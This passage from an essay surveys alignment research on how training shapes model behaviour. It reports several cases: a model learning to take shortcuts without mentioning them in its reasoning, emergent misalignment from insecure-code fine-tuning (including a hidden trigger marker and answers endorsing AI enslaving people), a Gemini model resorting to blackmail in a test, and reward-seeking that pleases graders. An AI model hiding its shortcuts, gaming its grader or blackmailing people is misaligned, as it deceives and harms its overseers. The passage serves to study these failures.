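Cases in which training produces something other than the behaviour wanted are harder for a designer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes one such case at Google. Models in training often find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, and Google penalises this. In one small run, which did not contribute to any product, the penalty accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

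*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

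This can be explained without Loosemore's argument. Training taught the system not to mention its shortcuts because the score rewarded leaving them out. A much simpler machine would have learned the same thing, so the case shows how hard it is to specify the right target but is little evidence about systems whose parts interact in complex ways.

Emergent misalignment is different because the behaviour that appeared was unrelated to the training target. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security hole. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave malicious or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

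*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the control experiments, secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The security holes alone were therefore not responsible. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models and weaker in others. In another version of the experiment, Betley's group put a marker in the requests that led to insecure code. The model then gave bad answers only when the marker was present, so testing without it would have found nothing wrong.

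Loosemore warned about this kind of quiet, global change from what looked like a small local adjustment. Betley's group found it by accident, but again an explanation followed within months. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal feature, associated with the speech of morally dubious characters, that was more active in the altered models. Turning it up produced bad answers, and turning it down reduced them. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. Apparently, training made the model play a bad character because that was an easier change than teaching it only to write bad code.

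Beneficial traits can also spread beyond the situations used in training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded truthfulness, acceptance of correction and similar traits in realistic situations. In one open model, the improvement carried over to kinds of situation not used in training. It was much weaker in two others, perhaps because they had less room to improve or because the training examples were not good enough for them.

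Removing a trait on purpose can be difficult. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that deleting the answers that show a bad habit frequently fails to keep it out of the new model. They studied a version of Gemini that got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts left both habits in place, while having a different teacher answer them removed both. They do not know which features of the answers pass on the habits.

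An engineer who wants to change one behaviour therefore cannot yet work out which training examples to change. This is Loosemore's global-local disconnect, now between training data and behaviour instead of between hand-written mechanisms and behaviour. It has not stopped people from building capable models, but it matters a great deal to those who, like Wilson, want to know what a model will do before they run it.

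### Predicting what training will select

Some researchers are trying to close that gap with theory. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait spread or die out, and checks it against several real training set-ups. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model predicts what its grader will reward and does that, whatever its users wanted.

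A rough calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose that each kind of task has its own trick, which a model tries in 10 per cent of its attempts at that kind, that it tries reward-seeking in 0.1 per cent of all attempts, and that both always succeed. With one kind of task, training reinforces the trick 100 times as often as reward-seeking. With 200 kinds in equal numbers, each trick accounts for only 0.05 per cent of all attempts, so training reinforces reward-seeking twice as often as any one trick. Reward-seeking and each trick are reinforced equally often at 100 kinds, or at 1,000 if reward-seeking starts ten times rarer. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a more careful toy model, where the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail.

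What a model does before reinforcement learning also affects what it does afterwards. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, behaviours that start out common tend to become more common. If two strategies earn the same score, training may settle on whichever the model already used more often, so a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell which it will be.

The changes that reinforcement learning makes to the weights may be simpler than expected. A layer's weights form a table. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole change in such a table with one number for each row and one for each column, and multiplied these to get the change in each entry. This kept more than 99 per cent of the improvement in reasoning. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it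 means 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The simplified change also grew in nearly a straight line during training. By extending the line from an early stage, they could finish training up to 2.5 times as fast and keep over 96 per cent of the performance. This held for eight models and seven versions of reinforcement learning.

That is a simple large-scale law in a system with billions of interacting parts, and it is useful to an engineer. It predicts how good a model will become at reasoning, but not which other traits the model will pick up on the way. The evidence on those traits is still thin. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of an OpenAI model from later in its reinforcement learning were more inclined to please their grader than earlier ones. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers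 have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo would be a good model for van der Weij's group to use in testing whether their framework can explain the difference, because so much of its training is public.
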